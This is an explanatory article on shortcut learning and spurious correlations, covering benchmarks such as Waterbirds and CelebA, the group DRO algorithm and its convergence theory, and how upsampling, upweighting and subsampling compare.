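# Group distributionally robust optimisation and upsampling as remedies for shortcut learning: what the evidence shows and where they fail

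## Shortcuts, groups and worst-group accuracy

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers also call such a feature a spurious correlation. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach. Its overall accuracy can stay high because most photographed cows stand on grass, while its accuracy on the exceptions is poor. Two common remedies, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) and upsampling, give the exceptions more influence during training.

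*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the term "shortcut". It describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer matched the category. At least three rules fit the training pictures: judge by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or judge by position. All three also work on test pictures with the same layout, so such a test cannot show which rule the network learned. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test data drawn like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically from it. The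 feature the rule relies on, here position, is also called a shortcut.

### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on group DRO and upsampling uses one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting each one onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl, such as a pelican or mallard) or a landbird (any other bird). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background and 5% on the other.

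The bird is the core feature, because it determines the label wherever anyone uses the model. The background is the spurious attribute, the property the shortcut relies on. These roles depend on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) points out that for someone classifying habitats, the background would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. The paper also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that arise during data collection. Waterbirds has elements of both, since real waterbirds do spend time on water, but the 95% rate is a design choice.

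A group is the set of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute. For example, two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) gives the sizes of these four groups.

| Group | Background points to the right label? | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
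|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Yes | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | No | 184 | 3.8% | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | No | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | Yes | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the minority groups. They have few training examples, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them. An example's group label records which group it belongs to. For Waterbirds, these labels required no extra annotation, because the people who pasted the birds onto the backgrounds knew which background they had chosen. For most other data, someone has to supply them. The bird labels contain some known errors, which could matter in a group of 56 images.

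### Why ordinary training rewards the shortcut

The standard way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over the training examples as small as possible. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If $n_g$ of the $n$ training examples belong to group $g$, and $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss within that group, then ERM minimises

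$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

An average over the training images weights each group by its size. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 images, so their weight is 1.2%. A rule that looks only at the background classifies 4,555 images correctly (95.0%), so a model could gain only on the remaining 240 by learning what the birds look like.

This arithmetic does not fully explain the shortcut, because a rule based on the bird would be even more accurate. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, which means that when several features predict the label, neural networks trained with ERM tend to prefer the ones that are easy to fit, such as background textures or watermarks (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*).

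LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a version of this for a small neural network. Each input is a long list of coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ, so neither predicts it alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority examples by a comfortable margin, they contribute little to further learning, and the core feature stays suppressed. As the number of coordinates grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the core feature if the shortcut were absent. The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. For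 a constant λ, which is closer to the 5% of Waterbirds, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the shortcut.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025) give a second proof, for linear regression, in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They split each input into a core part and a spurious part, and let the label depend only on the core part, plus noise. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with an unrelated one (a truck in front of the blue background that came with a boat) and measure how much the prediction still follows the old label. Without regularisation, and with enough data for a unique solution, this reliance is zero on average. With a penalty on large coefficients it is not zero, roughly because the penalty is smaller when the prediction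 is spread over two correlated features than when it depends on one. At the penalty strength that gives the best ordinary test loss, reliance on the spurious part is positive and still rising with the penalty, so tuning for average performance leaves the model partly reliant on the shortcut.

The result also bears on how to define a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious only if it adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides in training, and adds none in deployment. In Bombari and Mondelli's regression, the spurious part never adds such information, yet the model still uses it. Waterbirds is similar, because the species determines the label regardless of the background. The looser definition, a feature that predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, covers both cases.

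Models do not always learn a shortcut when exceptions to it are rare. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents that could search the web or run Python. They attached an irrelevant text cue either to all the factual questions or to all the mathematics questions in the training set. After training with one such cue on the factual questions, an agent searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the cue and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Cues on the mathematics questions had little comparable effect, although the imbalance was identical. The agents had improved on the factual questions but barely on the mathematics, and the shortcut formed only for the tool they had learned to use well.

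### What average accuracy hides

Average test accuracy usually weights the groups as ERM does, so it hides errors on groups that get little weight in training. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Worst-group accuracy, a model's lowest accuracy on any group, is the main measure used in this field.

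The two figures are consistent because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data. A 40% error rate in that group lowers average accuracy by about half a percentage point. A model that misclassified every waterbird on land and made no other mistake would still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

The 97.3% also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background, so that the rare groups are large enough to measure. Sagawa and colleagues compute accuracy for each group, then average the results using the training proportions as weights. A classifier that used only the background would score 95.0% on this weighted average but 50% on the raw test images. The validation set, which researchers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training, has the same balance, and its 133 waterbirds on land are more than twice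 as many as in the training set. Few practitioners have a validation set like this. Delzer and Bender observe that validation and test data often share the training data's spurious correlations, so a model can appear to perform well until it is deployed.

A model's worst group, the one on which it is least accurate, need not be a minority group, which is one with relatively few examples. In Waterbirds it usually is. An audit in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) again found the lowest accuracy on waterbirds on land, a minority group.

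### Memorisation and regularisation

The network with 60.0% worst-group accuracy classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. It could do this because it was overparameterised, meaning large enough to fit every training example. Its low worst-group accuracy came from poor generalisation. The generalisation gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on new data, was 2.7 percentage points on average but 40 for the worst group.

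The network may have used the background for most images and memorised the exceptions, which would not help it classify a new waterbird in a forest. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to overparameterised models' tendency to learn solutions that require memorising few examples. If the minority is small, a model can do this by relying on the shortcut and memorising the examples it gets wrong. They found that enlarging a model beyond the point where it fits all its training data can raise the error on minority groups even as average error falls.

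Memorisation is also a problem for any remedy that changes how much each group's training loss counts, because once the model fits every training example, those losses are all close to zero. Regularisation, which restrains a model from fitting its training data too closely, therefore recurs throughout the research on group DRO and upsampling.

An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ is a constant (unrelated to the λ of the XOR proof). A larger λ keeps the parameters smaller and makes a perfect fit harder. The usual value for a ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and the Waterbirds experiments of Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues used 1.0 as a "strong" penalty. Early stopping ends training before the model has fitted all the training images. In the same experiments, that meant one pass through the images instead of 300.

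Neither technique by itself favours the core feature. When a model trained on an average loss can no longer fit every example, it tends to misclassify those in the smallest groups, because errors there add least to the loss.

### CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments

Three other benchmarks recur beside Waterbirds. Their creators pasted nothing together, and the correlations in them take different shapes.

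CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. The smallest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. In the training set, 2% of the men and 24% of the women are blond, so gender predicts the label much better for men than for women. The test set has only 180 blond men, so misclassifying one of them lowers the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

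In MultiNLI, the model is given a pair of sentences and has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradictions often used negations, so the spurious attribute is the presence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the second sentence. Three labels and two attribute values give six groups. The smallest, entailment with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. About three quarters of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one, so the shortcut does not apply to most of the data.

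CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles. The label is whether raters judged a comment toxic, and the spurious attribute is whether it mentions a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. The two are weakly correlated. In the training set, 16% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of those that do not.

This benchmark has two versions, and their worst-group accuracies are not comparable. One version records only whether a comment mentions any identity, and combines this with the toxicity label to form four groups. The smallest is toxic comments that mention no identity, with 12,731 of 269,038 training examples. The other version comes from *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for changes in data that occur in practice. It combines each of eight identities with the two labels to form 16 groups. These groups overlap because a comment can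 mention several identities, and a comment that mentions none belongs to no group. The smallest in the test set is toxic comments that mention "other religions", with 520 examples. Some groups may also be harder for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Human raters may disagree more often about comments that mention a particular identity, as *WILDS* notes, and no training method can remove that kind of error.

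## How group DRO and upsampling work

Group DRO and upsampling keep ERM's weighted sum of group losses but change the weights. If there are $m$ groups, and $L_g(\theta)$ is again the average training loss in group $g$, all three methods work with

$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} w_g\, L_g(\theta), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

ERM uses $w_g = n_g/n$, and upsampling usually uses $w_g = 1/m$. Group DRO changes the weights during training, shifting them towards the groups with the highest loss. The 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight under ERM, 25% under upsampling, and anything between 0 and 100% under group DRO.

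### Where group DRO came from

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is much older than deep learning. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, trace it to work by Scarf in 1958. Instead of the loss on the training distribution, DRO minimises the largest loss over a whole set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions that the model might meet in use:

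$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example with input $x$ and label $y$. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ determines what kind of robustness the model gets. A common choice is a divergence ball, which contains every reweighting of the training data within some distance $\delta$ of the original, under a measure such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Each example can have its own weight, so the worst reweighting puts more weight on the examples with the highest losses, whether or not they have anything else in common.

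DRO over a divergence ball is a poor fit for classification, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst reweighting then shifts as much weight as δ allows from right answers to wrong ones, and that amount depends only on the fraction of answers that are wrong. So, unless the worst case is already 100% error, the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, and DRO ranks classifiers exactly as ERM does. On Waterbirds, it would rank a classifier that misclassifies all 240 minority images above one that makes 250 errors spread evenly over the groups. Training normally uses a smoother loss, but that does not fix the method. Hu and colleagues showed that, for binary classification, DRO then amounts to ERM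 with a steeper loss, which mainly makes the model more sensitive to outliers.

The remedy was to reweight categories of examples instead of individual examples. The user sorts the training data into categories, for example by class, by subclass, or by the time and place of collection, and all examples in a category share one weight. This assumes that the mix of categories may change between training and deployment, but the examples within each category will look the same. On a letter-recognition dataset, with the classes as categories, this method cut the error rate under the worst allowed mix from 36.6% with ERM to 22.5%, but raised the ordinary error rate from 14.3% to 19.3%.

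Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, applied the same idea to text. They had found that a language model trained on restaurant reviews became worse at predicting reviews when news articles made up 90% of its training data. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 32 to 43. They grouped the training sentences into ten topics with a clustering algorithm and minimised the loss on the worst mixture of topics in which no topic's share exceeded $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. This lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points compared with standard training. When they let the worst case be any set of sentences instead, perplexity went above 80, because the worst set can consist entirely of garbled sentences.

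Group DRO in its present form comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who changed how the groups are defined. They made a group for each combination of label and spurious attribute, so that the examples on which a known shortcut fails have their own groups. Grouping Waterbirds by class alone would put these examples in with the 95% of each class that appear on the matching background. Sagawa and colleagues also removed the limit on how far the mixture could move from the training data. With Oren and colleagues' limit at α = 0.2, the share of waterbirds on land could rise only from 1.2% to 5.8%, so a model could still do badly on them with little effect on the training objective.

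### Why the worst mixture is a single group

Write $P_g$ for the distribution of examples in group $g$. The uncertainty set of group DRO contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g P_g \; : \; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}.$$

A model's loss on a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when all the weight is on it. The worst mixture therefore consists of the worst group alone, or of several groups that tie for worst. If the four group losses are 0.1, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.3, an even mixture has a loss of 0.625, and the worst mixture, made up only of the third group, has a loss of 1.5. The search over infinitely many distributions reduces to a comparison of $m$ numbers, and the objective becomes

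$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta).$$

Researchers describe group DRO both as preparation for an unknown mix of groups and as training on the worst group. Both descriptions fit because if a model's loss is at most 0.4 on every group, it is at most 0.4 on any mix of them, so nobody needs to predict the mix.

The guarantee applies to new data only if two conditions hold. First, the training loss in each group must be close to the loss on new examples from that group, which fails when a model memorises its training data. Second, each group must look the same in deployment as it did in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, argue that small groups often violate the second condition, because a few dozen examples may not represent the group well. Their extension allows for shifts within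 each group as well as in the mix of groups. It measures the shift within a group by how far examples move in the network's internal representation, and allows larger shifts for smaller groups.

### The training algorithm

The maximum loss over groups is awkward to minimise directly, because calculating it exactly takes a pass through all the data after every change to the model. Training only on the currently worst group can also make the model jump back and forth between groups. Oren and colleagues picked the worst topics at each step from a running average of past losses. They reported that training could become unstable when α was small, so they gave every topic a minimum weight.

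Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight $q_g$ for each group and change the weights gradually. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal probability for every group, and pick a training example $(x, y)$ from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on that example.
3. Multiply $q_g$ by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where the step size $\eta_q$ controls how fast the weights move.
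4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the model by gradient descent on that example, with the gradient multiplied by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta; x, y)$, where $\eta_\theta$ is the learning rate.

Steps 3 and 4 update $q$ by exponentiated gradient ascent on $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$, whose derivative with respect to $q_g$ is $L_g(\theta)$. Ordinary gradient ascent would add a multiple of this loss to each weight, but the exponentiated version multiplies the weight by the exponential of the loss, which keeps all the weights positive. Hu and colleagues had already found that the worst mixture within a KL ball has weights of this exponential form.

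In practice, each training step uses a minibatch, a small random set of examples, so several groups' weights can change at once. Suppose all four weights are 0.25, the step size is 1 (large, for illustration), and the average losses are those in the example above.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | Weight after one update | Weight after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
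| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

The exponentials add up to 8.76, and dividing each by this sum gives the new weights. Group C now has about half the influence on the model. The last column repeats the update with the same losses, as if the model had not improved in between. In real training, once the model's loss on C falls below its loss on B, B's weight starts to grow relative to C's.

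Since each update multiplies the previous weight, $q_g$ is proportional to $\exp(\eta_q S_g)$, where $S_g$ is the sum of all the losses recorded for group $g$ so far. A group that was hard early in training therefore keeps some of its weight after the model has learned it. The strength of this effect depends on the step size $\eta_q$. With the losses above, one update at a step size of 0.01 would raise group C's weight only from 0.25 to 0.252, while one at 10 would raise it to more than 0.999, which is close to picking only the worst group.

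*STaR-DRO* (2026) describes how the group weights can stay uniform, favour the harder groups, or concentrate too much, depending on the step size, the smoothing of the losses and other factors. Its variant of the algorithm turns only the part of a weight above the uniform level into extra emphasis, with an upper bound, rather than applying the weights to the model directly. Groups that are not unusually hard therefore keep their normal influence.

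### How fast the algorithm converges

The algorithm is a two-player game, a standard device in optimisation. One update rule adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss, the other adjusts the group weights to increase it, and neither has to solve its problem fully at any step. If both rules do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight, the average of the models produced along the way is close to the group DRO solution.

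Sagawa and colleagues proved a rate for the case in which the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys in which training could get stuck. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the gap between the worst-group loss of the averaged model after $T$ steps and the lowest worst-group loss that any allowed model achieves. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T] \;\le\; 2m\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2 B_\nabla^2 + B_\ell^2 \log m\big)}{T}},$$

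where $B_\Theta$, $B_\nabla$ and $B_\ell$ are upper limits on the size of the parameters, the gradients and the loss. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps.

The factor $m$ in front comes from picking groups with equal probability. When one group has nearly all the weight, most steps go to examples that barely affect the model, and the estimates of the weighted loss become noisy. Under the bound, reducing the gap to $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $m^2 \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, proposed picking each group with probability $q_g$ instead. The model's gradient then needs no weight, because harder groups are already picked more often. They also proved that any algorithm needs at least about $m/\varepsilon^2$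 examples. Zhang and colleagues found that the analysis of the new method mishandled how each step's losses depend on earlier choices. They proved that a related method needs on the order of $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$ examples, which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

Later work has mostly made the algorithm more flexible. Earlier methods drew either one example per step or one from every group. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows any number in between, and the number can change from step to step, for instance with how much data human reviewers can label. For any fixed number per step, the total number of examples needed is still of order $m \log m / \varepsilon^2$.

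An improvement by a factor of $m$ matters less on the usual benchmarks, which have four or six groups, than it would with hundreds of groups. The bigger limitation is that none of these guarantees covers deep neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The proofs also concern the average of all the models produced during training, whereas practitioners normally keep just one of them. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments with neural networks, however, the algorithm was stable and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

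### Extra priority for small groups

Group DRO equalises training losses, but the model can still do much worse on new examples from one group than from another. Sagawa and colleagues saw this on Waterbirds even with a strong L2 penalty. The gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They therefore added a term to each group's loss that stands in for its expected generalisation gap:

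$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \Big\{ L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}.$$

The square root follows theoretical bounds on generalisation, which usually shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The user has to tune the constant $C$. Sagawa and colleagues tried whole numbers from 0 to 5, and a value of 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds.

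With $C = 2$, the adjustment is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The model's training loss on the large group must be about 0.23 higher than on the small one before the large group counts as worse. The adjustment does not depend on θ, so it does not change the gradient within a group. It changes only the group weights, because it is added to the loss in the exponential of step 3. ERM has no such weights, so the adjustment would have no effect there.

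The formula depends only on group size, but two groups of the same size can differ in how hard they are to learn. It can also overcorrect, as at $C = 4$, where the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones. Jo and colleagues use the same $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ scaling for a different purpose, to set how much shift they allow within a group.

### Upsampling, upweighting and subsampling

There are three simple ways to give all groups equal influence without tracking their losses:

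- Upsampling draws minority-group examples more often. To draw an example, the training program picks a group with equal probability and then picks an example within it.
- Upweighting draws examples as usual but multiplies the loss of each by a constant that is larger for smaller groups. For equal influence, the constant is $n/(m\,n_g)$.
- Subsampling discards examples from the larger groups at random, once, before training, until every group is as small as the smallest.

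Papers use different names for these methods. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists several inconsistencies, such as the use of "reweighting" for a method that changes how often examples appear. Sagawa and colleagues call their baseline "upweighting", but it is upsampling as defined here, because they drew examples from each group with equal probability. All three methods can balance classes instead of groups, which needs no group labels but leaves the groups within each class unequal.

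An epoch is a round of training with as many draws as there are training images, which is 4,795 for Waterbirds. Equal sampling gives each of the four groups about 1,199 of those draws.

| Group | Training images | Average draws per image and epoch with upsampling | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 56 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 56 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 56 |
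| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.1 | 56 |

Each waterbird on land appears about 21 times per epoch, while about 70% of the landbirds on land do not appear in a given epoch. The average number of draws per image, $n/(m\,n_g)$, is also the constant used for upweighting. Subsampling leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. It avoids repetition and makes each epoch much shorter, but it discards 3,442 of the 3,498 landbirds on land and any variety they contained.

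Upsampling and upweighting have the same expected gradient. Under upsampling, each group comes up with probability $1/m$, so the average gradient is

$$\sum_g \frac{1}{m}\,\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

Under upweighting, a group comes up with probability $n_g/n$ and its gradient is multiplied by $n/(m\,n_g)$. The group sizes cancel:

$$\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\cdot\frac{n}{m\,n_g}\,\nabla L_g(\theta) \;=\; \sum_g \frac{1}{m}\,\nabla L_g(\theta).$$

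If every step used the whole training set, the two methods would therefore produce the same model from the same starting point. Subsampling also gives each group a weight of $1/m$, but it computes $L_g$ from far fewer images, so it has a different objective.

### Why equal averages can still train differently

Training uses minibatches, and their gradients vary around the average. Sagawa and colleagues used minibatches of 128 images. With ordinary sampling, a minibatch of that size contains 1.5 waterbirds on land on average, and more than a fifth of minibatches contain none. Upweighting multiplies the loss of each of these images by 21.4, so the group has no influence on some steps and a large influence on others. With upsampling, a minibatch contains about 32 of these images at their normal weight, so the group's influence is much steadier.

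An, Ying and Zhu (2020) worked out the size of this effect in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. If a group makes up a fraction $f_g$ of the data and should have a weight of $a_g$, its contribution to the average squared gradient is proportional to $a_g$ under upsampling and to $a_g^2/f_g$ under upweighting. For waterbirds on land, the contribution is 21 times as large under upweighting as under upsampling. If gradients were equally large in all four groups, the average squared gradient on Waterbirds would be about 7.3 times as large under upweighting.

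Noise of this kind can change where training ends up. An and colleagues constructed a problem with one parameter and two valleys, in which the better valley belongs to a group that should have 60% of the weight but makes up only 10% of the data. When training started near the bottom of the better valley with a learning rate of 0.5, a run with upweighting moved to the worse valley, while a run with upsampling stayed. Under their stability conditions, the better valley is stable at learning rates up to 2 with upsampling, but only up to 0.33 with upweighting. So upweighting can work, but may need a much lower learning rate. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) likewise attributes the greater stability of upsampling to less variable updates.

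Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Upsample or Upweight?*, compared the two methods on full-sized translation models, using one language pair with tens of millions of sentence pairs and another, English to Romanian, with 600,000. The variance of the gradient's size between minibatches was 0.62 with upsampling and 2.25 with upweighting. Upsampling always reached a low validation loss sooner, but with enough training both methods reached the same loss. Li and colleagues also state a theorem that upweighting never has the lower variance. By An and colleagues' formula, this holds when gradients are about equally large across groups, but not in every case. Once a network has memorised its rare examples, their gradients are close to zero, and upsampling could lose its advantage or even have the higher variance.

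Repeated examples are a problem for both methods. Over the 300 epochs for which Sagawa and colleagues trained their unregularised Waterbirds models, upsampling would show the network each image of a waterbird on land about 6,400 times. They used no data augmentation, such as random cropping, so every repetition would be identical. The network would have more chances to memorise the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, but would gain no information about what others look like. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the models with the strongest upsampling began to overfit the Romanian data before they had finished learning the larger language pair.

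Upweighting shows each example less often than upsampling does, but each showing counts for more, so it does not avoid overfitting. LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes rather than groups and trained for a long time without early stopping. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with both upsampling and upweighting. They suspect overfitting to the minority group within the smaller class. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how noisy and fast training is, and much less in whether they eventually overfit.

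One way to limit repetition is to upsample less. Li and colleagues draw from each group with a probability proportional to $n_g^{1/\tau}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size and τ is the temperature. A temperature of 1 gives ordinary sampling, and a very high one gives nearly equal sampling across groups. On Waterbirds, a temperature of 2 would give waterbirds on land 6.6% of the draws, so each image would be drawn about 5.7 times per epoch. In their translation experiments, Li and colleagues started with a temperature of 5 and lowered it to 1 halfway through training. Compared with a constant temperature of 5, this gave the same translation quality for the smaller languages and better quality for the larger ones.

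### Fixed weights and moving weights

Upsampling sets the group weights before training according to group size, while group DRO adjusts them during training according to loss. Like upsampling, the group DRO algorithm picks groups with equal probability, and it starts with a weight of $1/m$ on each of the $m$ groups. If the step size $\eta_q$ is zero, these weights never change, and the algorithm is equivalent to upsampling with the learning rate divided by $m$.

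Group DRO and upsampling behave differently when a group's size doesn't reflect its difficulty. Upsampling can give extra weight to a small group that is already easy, and reduce the weight of a large group that the model still gets wrong. Group DRO responds to both cases. When the loss is convex, all groups with nonzero weight at the group DRO solution have the same loss, and groups with lower losses have zero weight. Upsampling minimises the unweighted average of the group losses, which can leave large differences between them. Whether a different set of fixed weights would reproduce the group DRO solution depends on whether the loss is convex.

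Weighting groups by their loss also has a drawback, because some groups have a high loss that no model can remove, perhaps including those with disputed labels in CivilComments. Group DRO keeps shifting weight to such a group even when the model can learn nothing more from it. Oren and colleagues met this problem with news text, which is inherently harder to predict than restaurant reviews. They subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the topic's difficulty, obtained from a simple model of word pairs. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on the news. Sagawa and colleagues' version does not include such a correction. Soma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues consider another safeguard, minimising the average loss of the $k$ worst groups instead of the single worst. This caps every weight at $1/k$, so one outlier group cannot dominate training.

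### What each method needs

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, as do upsampling, upweighting and subsampling when they balance groups. None of them needs group labels once the model is in use, because the groups affect only the training loss. The labels also have to describe the shortcut the model uses. If nobody has recorded each bird's background, or if the model relies on something other than the background, the balanced groups do not separate the examples on which the shortcut fails.

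The validation set also needs group labels, though it can be much smaller than the training set. Regularisation is essential for group DRO and upsampling, and average accuracy is a poor guide to how much to use. Sagawa and colleagues therefore chose the L2 penalty and stopping point for group DRO, upsampling and ERM by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This means that even their ERM baseline used group information that ordinary training does not have. If the validation set is as skewed as the training set, accuracy on the smallest group is estimated from very few examples. A validation set of 1,200 images with the training proportions of Waterbirds, for instance, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land.

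Group DRO has the most settings to tune because it adds the step size $\eta_q$ and the constant $C$ to the learning rate, the penalty and the stopping point. In their main comparison on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths for each method. They tested values of $C$ above zero at only one of those strengths, to limit the advantage group DRO would gain from a wider search. They still tried eight combinations of penalty and $C$ for group DRO, compared with three penalties for upsampling.

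## What the theory proves about reweighting

### When fixed weights can replace group DRO

For a convex loss, some fixed set of group weights always reproduces the group DRO solution. If θ* minimises the worst-group loss, then it also minimises the average loss on some mixture of the groups, Q*. Sagawa and colleagues proved this for losses that are continuous and convex in the parameters on every example, provided that the set of allowed models and the uncertainty set are both convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded).

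The proof uses the two-player game behind the training algorithm. Under these conditions, taking the minimum over models and the maximum over mixtures gives the same value in either order, so there is a pair (θ*, Q*) such that no mixture is worse than Q* for θ*, and no model does better than θ* on Q*.

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, and its losses on two groups are θ² and 4(1 − θ)². Equal weights give θ = 0.8, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. Group DRO gives θ = 2/3, where both losses are 0.44. Fixed weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give the same answer as group DRO, but these weights depend on the shapes of the two losses, not on group sizes. Finding such weights is generally as hard as solving group DRO itself, so Sagawa and colleagues describe common choices, such as weighting by inverse group size, as heuristics. Even the right weights may not single out the group DRO solution θ*. If the losses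 were θ and 1 − θ, equal weights would give every θ between 0 and 1 the same average loss, although only θ = 0.5 minimises the worst loss.

Without convexity, the equivalence can fail. Sagawa and colleagues' counterexample has two data points and three models. One model, θ*, has a loss of 0.6 on both points. Each of the other two has a low loss on one point and a loss of 1.0 on the other. If the low loss is 0.1, for example, equal weights give each of these two models an average loss of 0.55, compared with 0.6 for θ*. Unequal weights lower the average for one of them further. No fixed weighting therefore selects θ*, even though it has the lowest worst-case loss.

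The counterexample proves that suitable weights do not always exist, but it does not prove that any particular neural network lacks them. It also concerns exact minimisers, which training may not find. Under some regularity conditions, some weighting makes the gradient at θ* zero, so a training run could in principle stop there even though θ* does not minimise the weighted loss.

### Why weights fade once a model fits its training data

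The equivalence matters when the groups compete, so that a lower loss on one means a higher loss on another. An overparameterised model may face no such conflict. A model with zero loss on every training example minimises the average loss, the worst-group loss and every weighted sum of the group losses at once. Many models may fit the data this well, and the one that training finds depends on the optimisation algorithm. The algorithm's tendency to reach some of these models rather than others is called its implicit bias.

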